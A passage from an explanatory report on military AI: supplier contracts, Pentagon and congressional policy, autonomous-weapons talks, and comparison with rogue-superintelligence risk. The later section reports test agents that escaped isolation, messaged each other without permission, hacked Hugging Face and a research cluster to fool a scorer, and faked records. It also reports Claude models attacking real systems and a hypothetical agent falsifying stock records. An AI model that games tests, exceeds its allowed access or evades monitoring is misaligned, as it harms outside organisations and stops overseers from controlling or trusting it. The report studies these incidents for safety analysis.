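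Other developers have said less about their terms. According to press reports, xAI agreed in February to allow all lawful uses. Google reportedly agreed in April to allow "any lawful government purpose", with wording that its models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That wording is more a statement of intent than an enforceable limit, because the contract reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

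| Developer | Accepts all lawful uses | Stated limits | How it can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare | Contract, and possibly training |
| OpenAI | Yes | Similar, but tied largely to existing law and policy | Contract and its own safety software |
| Google | Reportedly yes | Similar, but with no veto | Little, as reported |
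| xAI | Reportedly yes | None made public | None made public |

Competition among suppliers weakens the limits that any one of them sets. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. If four companies can do a job and three accept it, the fourth company's refusal doesn't prevent the use. The refusal may still have an effect if that company has the best product, or if its objection persuades legislators to act.

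### Replacing a model inside a working system

The Pentagon depends on a few suppliers even when it can choose among them. Only a handful of companies develop leading language models, and fewer have clearance for secret networks. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, but the Pentagon allowed six months for removing Claude, so a replacement has to come from a company that already has clearance.

To switch to a new model, engineers have to rewrite instructions that worked with the old one, reconnect the tools and repeat the security tests. Users then have to learn how the new model fails. An analyst who knows that the old model often missed the date of a report may not notice that the new one confuses place names.

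A fixed deadline can create a safety risk, as some hypothetical figures show. Suppose that a platform uses a model for 60 tasks, from summarising intercepts to ranking targets, and that a team needs a week to test the replacement on each task. Three teams finish in 20 weeks, or 140 days, which leaves 40 of the 180 days. If 15 tasks fail and each needs two more weeks of repairs and testing, the work takes another 70 days and ends 30 days late. The staff then has to drop some functions, ask for more time or use functions that nobody has properly tested.

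The government's conduct also suggests that Claude was hard to give up. Trump and Hegseth banned Anthropic but required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Claude Mythos Preview.

Contractors face the same problem with less warning. National Law Review points out that under the D.C. Circuit's reading, even ordinary features, such as the ability to cut off customers who don't pay, could make a supplier a risk. The journal writes for contractors, who have an interest in a narrow law, but nothing it reports from the majority's reasoning clearly exempts such features.

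An army can reduce its dependence on one supplier by keeping a second model tested and ready, and by owning the test questions and instructions so that it doesn't have to start again when it switches. It should also agree with each supplier on how to end the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a transition, and a contract could have required that help.

### What US policy requires

When suppliers accept all lawful uses, the remaining limits come from the law and the Pentagon's own rules. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. In one of its headings, he promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He also strongly emphasizes speed, including getting new commercial models to users within 30 days of public release.

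The Pentagon has meanwhile cut offices that could find problems. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees independent weapons testing to shrink from 94 people to 46. The department also cut its civilian-harm teams heavily before the strike on the school in Minab. Congress wrote the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre into law in 2022, so Hegseth can shrink it but can't legally abolish it by himself.

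Congress has mostly asked for information rather than banning uses:

| Measure | What it would do or does | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for 2025 | States that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | Law |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Requires a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, and notice to Congress of waivers from the Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive | Law |
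| House defence bill for 2027 | Would require the Pentagon to send Congress its final Minab report | Not yet law |
| Senate bill on AI incidents | Would cover incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon | Not yet law |
| AI Guardrails Act | Would bar the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons | Not yet law |

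The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions the Senate bill on incident reports. These reports would be useful because a supplier that can't see how armed forces use its model may otherwise never learn that the model failed.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, shortly after the ban. It would turn limits similar to Anthropic's into law, which answers the objection that a private company shouldn't set them. It would also apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid the limits by switching suppliers. But the law would still have to be enforced inside secret programmes, and someone could give "human authorisation" with a hasty click.

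### European law and international declarations

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who makes or buys it. A forecasting program developed only for army warehouses is exempt, but if the company also sells it to a water utility, the civilian version has to meet the act's requirements.

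The EU's reasons are that defence remains mainly the responsibility of its member states and that the law of war suits military operations better. The second reason is a fair argument for targeting, where the law of war has detailed rules. It is weaker for a model that drafts plans or predicts when a gearbox will fail, because the law of war has few rules on testing such software. Member states can fill this gap with national rules.

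Governments have also signed declarations about military AI, none of them legally binding:

| Declaration | Who supports it | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the United States, but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight, training, testing, and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States, but not China | Human responsibility, appropriate human involvement, and human control over nuclear decisions |
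| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, but neither the United States nor China | Human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing |

Support fell from about 60 states for the first of the last two texts to 35 for the second, less than 18 months later. The texts differ, however, so some states may have objected to particular wording. Separate talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty.

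A declaration can still help a government that wants to comply. Allies can write its commitments into joint exercises and contracts, for example by refusing to share target data with a system that has no tested way to switch it off. Inspectors and journalists can compare a government's conduct with what it signed. None of the three declarations creates an inspector, requires states to publish test results or penalizes violations, so in practice each government judges its own compliance.

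## How these risks compare with autonomous weapons

Most diplomacy on military AI concerns weapons that choose their own targets. A treaty banning them would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved the target and launched the missiles.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon uses sensors to detect anything that fits a general description, such as the shape and heat of a tank. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the user may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when or where.

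The US definition is nearly the same. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", as quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The directive also has a category for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. These include many "fire-and-forget" missiles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

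People often mix up these categories, as Just Security complains. Four examples show where the US directive puts the boundaries:

| Example | Who selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Maven lists a launcher and an officer approves the strike | The officer | Decision support, not a weapon |
| A missile homes in on a ship that an officer picked | The officer | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles while the crew watches and can stop it | The machine | Autonomous weapon under supervision |
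| A drone searches an area for radars and attacks one | The machine | Autonomous weapon |

AI that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under either the ICRC's definition or the American one, because the software does not apply force itself and a person formally selects each target.

For the weapons it covers, the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon has never clarified, according to the Arms Control Association. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", although officials and journalists often assume it does. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive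 them. The deputy secretary can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive also exempts cyber weapons, so it would not cover an AI agent that attacked a power grid without approval.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), so the public debate still concerns the January 2023 text.

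### Following a target and choosing one

The Ukrainian drones that can finish an attack after losing their link to the pilot follow a target the pilot has already chosen. While the link works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed. Onboard software then compares each new frame with the marked image and steers towards the best match.

The difference can disappear if the software loses the vehicle. If a tank drives behind a row of trees and a farm truck comes out on the other side, the software may lock on to the truck by mistake. If its designers have programmed it to look for another vehicle of the same kind whenever it loses the first, the software is choosing a target. Someone assessing such a drone should therefore ask what it does after losing its target. It could climb and wait for the link to return, fly into an empty field, or start searching.

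CSIS reports that target recognition and help with navigation are already routine on Ukrainian drones. Most missions still involve many people. A strike by one small drone typically takes a team of three to six, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

The evidence on Russia's V2U drone is harder to interpret. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later in the article it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements may use different standards. For CSIS, true autonomy includes planning a route and choosing how to strike. A drone that can do neither is still an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition if it picks its own target.

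Simpler autonomous weapons that don't need modern AI have existed for decades. Some naval guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, circles over an area and dives at sources of radar signals. A radar signal is much easier to identify than a soldier or a truck, so the record of these weapons is a poor guide to how a drone with image recognition would behave in a town.

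Activists believe that drones have independently attacked targets in a few conflicts, but that armies don't yet widely use drones this way, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Individual cases are difficult to prove. In 2021, UN investigators reported that Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link, but they didn't establish that one had chosen and killed a person. A drone's wreckage may contain a computer that can select targets, but finding it doesn't show whether the computer selected the target in that attack.

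### The Geneva talks

Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, 76 were, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

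They had to weaken the text to get that consensus. IANS, citing The Washington Post, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. That requirement might have applied to decision-support systems as well as weapons, depending on its wording.

In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations. According to A News, the ICRC said 163 states supported it, more than four-fifths of the UN's members. Opponents couldn't block it because the Assembly doesn't need consensus, but the resolution isn't binding.

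Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to start negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Ukraine supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, even though Ukraine's forces depend heavily on drones.

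Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Some had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend making the instrument binding, but the same three opponents could block that in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

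Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, where they would not need Russian or American consent. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not cover two of the main developers.

### Where to draw the legal line

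Human rights groups and the ICRC want binding rules on weapons that select targets themselves. Under the law of war, an attacker has to judge whether a target is military and whether the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. A person who doesn't know what a weapon will hit, or when, can't make that judgement about the actual strike. It's also harder to assign responsibility, because the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each say they didn't choose the target.

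In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups call for rules before autonomous weapons become "entrenched in military practice". They see this as urgent because armies rarely give up weapons they rely on. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set a precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before armies had come to depend on them. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people.

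In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse that soldiers are using may be a lawful target, but it isn't military by nature, so an autonomous weapon couldn't attack it under this proposal.

A second group of critics thinks that a rule against machines selecting targets misses the larger harm today, because it requires a person to choose the target but not to check it carefully. Israeli officers reportedly approved some of Lavender's suggestions after about 20 seconds, and the target entry for the school in Minab was years out of date. Adding a hasty approval may save very few lives, and may even make things worse by letting a government claim that people are in control. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a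 Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official said that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders are in charge of every decision. This can be true even if a commander approves whatever the software suggests.

Widening the definition of a weapon wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. CSIS proposes including software that directs weapons, mainly so that the United States can develop it faster and under proper supervision. But its definition would still cover software only if it acts "without further intervention by a human operator", which excludes Maven as long as someone clicks "approve". A defence bill from June 2026 comes closer to solving the problem. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it would bar the Pentagon from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but like the directive,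 it doesn't define those levels.

Opponents of a new treaty reply that the law of war already covers every weapon. If an autonomous weapon can't tell soldiers from civilians, using it among civilians is already illegal. If it can, a ban might force an army to use a less accurate weapon.

They also point out that an army that needs a person for every attack can lose much of its force to jamming, because most drones that lose their link fall from the sky or drift off course. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the US military wrote that the speed of war and its rivals' progress "may require" it to adopt completely autonomous systems. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every fight in which it uses such systems, and that the United States learns nothing by waiting. A treaty that Russia ignored would widen this gap.

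This argument is stronger against one country limiting itself than against a treaty that binds both sides, because a country that gives up a weapon loses little if its enemy gives it up too. Such a treaty depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

Relying on existing law also means relying on each government to police itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon's directive for its waivers and vague terms. In October, GAO published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Eisner reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

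### Two test cases

Suppose software nominates 100 targets an hour and one officer has to decide on them all, which gives her 36 seconds for each. She can read the label and look at a picture but will rarely have time to open a second source. If nine in ten nominations are right, as the Israeli army's sample suggested for Lavender, ten an hour are wrong. If she catches half, she still approves five wrong targets an hour, or 40 in an eight-hour shift. Checking each target for six minutes would require ten officers.

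Suppose a commander launches a drone that picks its own target. It is allowed to attack only mobile air-defence radars, inside a square of desert ten kilometres wide, for half an hour. Its software detects 90 percent of radars and mistakes 5 percent of trucks for them. If the square contains four radars and no trucks, every object it flags is a radar. If there are also 40 trucks, it will flag 3.6 radars and two trucks on average, so more than a third of the objects it flags are trucks. Limiting the area therefore protects civilians only if the commander has checked who is there.

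The half-hour limit matters for the same reason. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in that time, so one that was far outside the square at launch could be inside it before the drone stops searching. With a five-minute limit, the commander would only have to check for trucks within five kilometres of the square. She could also watch the roads and call the drone back, as long as the link works.

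A complete ban on machine selection would forbid the drone but allow the 36-second approvals, even though the drone would probably endanger fewer civilians in an empty desert. The ICRC's proposal handles the drone better, because it would probably allow the attack on the radar, which is military by nature, but not the same drone's attack on "armed men" in a town. Like the ban, though, it wouldn't affect the officer with 100 targets an hour.

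Existing law applies to both autonomous weapons and AI systems that nominate targets. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to take feasible precautions when she chooses the area and time of its search, and an army that could assign ten officers to check nominated targets will struggle to justify assigning one. But the law sets no maximum area for a search and no minimum time for checking a target. After a mistaken strike, a court would have to decide what was feasible, probably using records that the army controls.

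The cases support separate rules for decision support and autonomous weapons. Decision support needs enough reviewers and an independent source for each target. Autonomous weapons need limits on where, when and what they may attack, because no one will review their choice of targets.

### Comparing the two concerns

| | AI that recommends targets | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of use | Large: Maven alone has more than 100,000 users, though many never choose a target | Older defensive weapons are common; reports of AI drones choosing targets are few |
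| Evidence of harm | Several documented cases, but AI's share of the blame is uncertain | Deaths involving automated air defence; little proof about newer drones |
| Accountability | A named person approves, but may have had no real chance to find the error | The commander who activates the weapon is responsible, but didn't pick the target |
| Speed of escalation | Fast, but an approval can still interrupt it | Potentially within seconds |
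| Ease of verification | Difficult without access to secret logs | Difficult, because selection may depend on a software setting |

Decision support is a larger concern than autonomous weapons today, both in scale and in evidence of harm, but that could change within a few years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and a Pentagon memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants Congress to give the command special powers, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing ones if Congress doesn't act. The command will also handle drones that people fly by remote control, so its size won't be a measure of how many weapons choose their own targets.

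Autonomous weapons are the greater danger when two armed forces meet in a tense situation. Suppose drones from both sides patrol a border, and each returns fire two seconds after an attack. They would exchange ten shots in 20 seconds, which is less time than the officer in the first case spends on one target. If a person had to approve each shot and took 36 seconds to do so, the same exchange would take six minutes, which may be long enough for someone to call headquarters and ask whether the first shot was a mistake.

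Neither use is easy to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for human approval, and an update could change the software across a whole fleet overnight. Logs that record when each person approved a target would help with both uses, but governments will be reluctant to share them because the logs also reveal how an army finds its targets.

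Physical limits on a weapon are easier to check than limits in its software. An inspector can test a drone's battery, and a drone whose battery lasts only half an hour can't search for three hours. It is much harder for an inspector to establish that the drone will attack only radars, because that limit is in the software.

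## How these risks compare with rogue superintelligence

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farm truck for a radar is doing its job badly. People who fear a rogue superintelligence worry instead about a system that is extremely good at pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it, and that people can no longer correct or stop. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, is still hypothetical, but some of the behaviour that worries these people appeared in tests in 2026.

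### The argument for loss of control

The argument has four steps, and it fails if any one of them is wrong.

The rogue superintelligence scenario starts when developers build a system that can plan, research and persuade better than people can. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry about such machines to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950.

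The next step in the argument is that the system's goals differ from ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent system could have a harmful or pointless goal. Developers can't simply write the right goal into a modern AI model. They train it by rewarding certain results, and it may learn to get the reward in ways they didn't intend.

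The system then resists correction. Bostrom argues that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. In his best-known thought experiment, a superintelligence has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It kills people without malice, because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

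Finally, the system needs access to power, such as computers, money, weapons or people who follow its advice. It might gain this access by hacking or persuasion, or people might simply grant it. Armed forces and utilities already give AI a little of this power when they connect it to target lists and pumps.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is among the works that find accounts of rogue superintelligence too abstract. It calls them "comparatively vague", a criticism that was easier to make before July 2026.

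### Test agents that broke into real systems

That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software, and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

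OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack was pointless even for that purpose, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

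Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. Others joined even though they wrote that it went beyond their task. One waited until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

OpenAI blames the incident on four kinds of behaviour: cheating on tests, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. OpenAI had also run the tests without its usual safeguards. Its software for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than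 100.

The incident prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but a laboratory that runs so many tests can still harm several outsiders. Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

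Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
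- A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

This order is encouraging, but Anthropic itself cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish that newer models behave better.

The two companies interpret their incidents differently. Anthropic saw no evidence that a model pursued a goal of its own, and considers its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend). OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Anthropic has an interest in distinguishing itself from a rival, but the cases do differ, because OpenAI's agents broke out of isolation while Claude used a connection that people had left open.

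A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. These views are compatible because the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on the AI being malicious.

The incidents provide some evidence for each step of that argument, but much less for the last two:

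| Step | Evidence from the incidents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents found and combined previously unknown software flaws | Superiority over people in most fields |
| Different goals | Hundreds of agents pursued a test score by means outside their task | A lasting goal beyond the test |
| Resistance to correction | About 7% of the examined records contained faked entries, as small trials of ways to fool the scorer | An attempt to stop people from switching the agents off |
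| Access to power | Agents gained control of research computers and some of another company's servers | Control of weapons or essential services, or the means to survive a shutdown |

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse harm, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how training had caused it. They also relied heavily on AI to analyse the records because there were too many to read.

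The incidents show that an AI agent may break into a water company's systems without anyone having chosen to attack the company. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected connections, so the basic defences against human attackers would help here too. Armed forces run a similar risk when they give agents tasks without an acceptable way to fail. If an army orders a supply agent to bring every base up to 500 batteries when the warehouse is empty, the agent might change the stock records instead of reporting the shortage. That would do the same damage as an enemy falsifying the records.

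### Four views of what deserves priority

Heidy Khlaaf thinks present harms deserve priority. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry. In *Mind the Gap*, which makes the security case against commercial models in military systems, she and her colleagues argue that discussion of hypothetical AI-enabled weapons has drawn attention away from how armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting. On this view, people's use of unreliable systems is a more urgent danger than a superintelligent system escaping human control.

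This view has the best evidence of actual deaths, although AI's share of the blame often remains unclear, as in Minab. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* likewise urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". But past harm provides little evidence about a danger that may grow as AI becomes more capable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that society can care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. As its title suggests, it reasons that the bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously.

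Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rank loss of control first among AI risks. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what the systems will want. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development.

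Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on AI, are less certain of disaster but also consider extinction a serious possibility. Hinton said in 2023 that the ethical problems AI researcher Timnit Gebru had raised were not "existentially serious", as Kasirzadeh reports. The best reason for this ranking is that a military can correct its target database after a mistaken strike, but nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control over a superintelligence. The argument's weakness is that its later steps still rest mostly on reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

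Kasirzadeh rejects the sharp division between the two concerns. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a permanent collapse. Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-assisted manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

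Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, examine whether military AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths in several regions within at most several years. They think autonomous weapons are unlikely to cause one soon, given what armies can produce and afford. They see a much higher risk in combining AI with nuclear weapons, and they warn that even AI used for logistics or intelligence could contribute indirectly. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, considers AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk of military AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more broadly that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to make other threats to humanity worse.

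Competition and dependence on AI could contribute to both kinds of risk. An army that fears a faster enemy may give its reviewers less time, and a laboratory that fears a faster rival may train a stronger model before it understands the last one. Once either relies on AI for daily work, switching it off becomes harder. This account is plausible but hard to test, because Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is a thought experiment and almost any harm could be said to contribute to some future collapse.

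Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree that AI needs an exceptional response. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations were slow to adopt them. They recommend resilience, in which society prepares to absorb failures and attacks instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

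The slow progress of AI at the grid operator PJM and in military maintenance fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the rapid spread of GenAI.mil through the Pentagon doesn't. However, they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. The incidents also give their account mixed support. Ordinary monitoring would have caught OpenAI's agents early, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

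### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

If warnings about extinction drew attention away from mistaken strikes and insecure water plants, the choice between these views would matter even to people who think both dangers are real. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that such warnings are a distraction and questions each step. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may then have made people worry about extinction.

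*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how headlines about AI affect individuals' views, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

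The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not statistically clear |
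| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not statistically clear | +0.07, not statistically clear |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not statistically clear |

These judgements account for the number of hypotheses tested. Only the 0.42-point fall in perceived impact looks like distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than a catastrophe.

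The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, so they don't show how years of such headlines affect a reader or how a minister divides a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't settle the effect on political agendas, research funding and regulation, which the stronger version of the distraction claim is about. The immediate harms in the experiments were mostly civilian, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results may not apply to military targeting.

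People who want the public to take AI seriously may achieve more by discussing present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about near-term harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health, raised concern more than those about extinction. Some of the researchers work for an organisation that campaigns on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

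### What an expected-loss calculation can settle

One way to compare a likely, limited disaster with an unlikely, enormous one is to multiply each loss by its probability. If an event like GovAI's $100 billion blackout has a 1 percent chance each year, its expected cost is $1 billion a year. A 0.1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

To put both on one scale, suppose that the chance of extinction covers the next 50 years and that society would pay $1 million to prevent one death. Both assumptions are illustrative, and US agencies generally use a much higher value for a life. The comparison then depends almost entirely on the probability of extinction:

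| Chance of extinction over 50 years | Expected deaths | Average cost per year | Compared with the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | $8 trillion | 8,000 times as large |
| 0.1% | 8 million | $160 billion | 160 times as large |
| 1 in 160,000 | 50,000 | $1 billion | Equal |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $160 million | About one-sixth |

The 5 percent in the first row comes from a survey cited by Hoes and Gilardi. It was machine-learning researchers' median estimate of the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as human extinction. The survey measures what researchers believe, and no experiment can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million for something that has never happened. The blackout's 1 percent is also a guess, although engineers can at least study past blackouts and test parts of the grid.

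People who dismiss the smallest probabilities may ignore a real danger, but if they accept them all, they can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster. The calculation can't show which mistake is worse.

A larger expected loss also doesn't mean that the next dollar should go there. Suppose a government has $100 million a year to spend. If it pays for utilities to practise running their plants by hand, and this halves the average cost of blackouts, it saves $500 million a year. If it pays for research on controlling superintelligence, the benefit depends on how much the research lowers the 0.1 percent chance of extinction:

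| Use of $100 million a year | Effect | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Practising manual operation | Halves the cost of blackouts | $500 million |
| Control research, if it works well | Lowers the chance of extinction by a hundredth, to 0.099% | $1.6 billion |
| Control research, if it works less well | Lowers it by a thousandth, to 0.0999% | $160 million |

The research is the best choice in one case and the worst in the other, and nobody could measure the difference between 0.099 and 0.0999 percent. Utilities can test whether their staff can run a pump by hand, which is a good reason to fund practicing this. But governments that paid only for what they could measure would never prepare for a new kind of disaster.

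### Measures that serve both concerns

Some precautions are worth taking whichever probabilities are right:

| Measure | Benefit for today's military and infrastructure risks | Benefit against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
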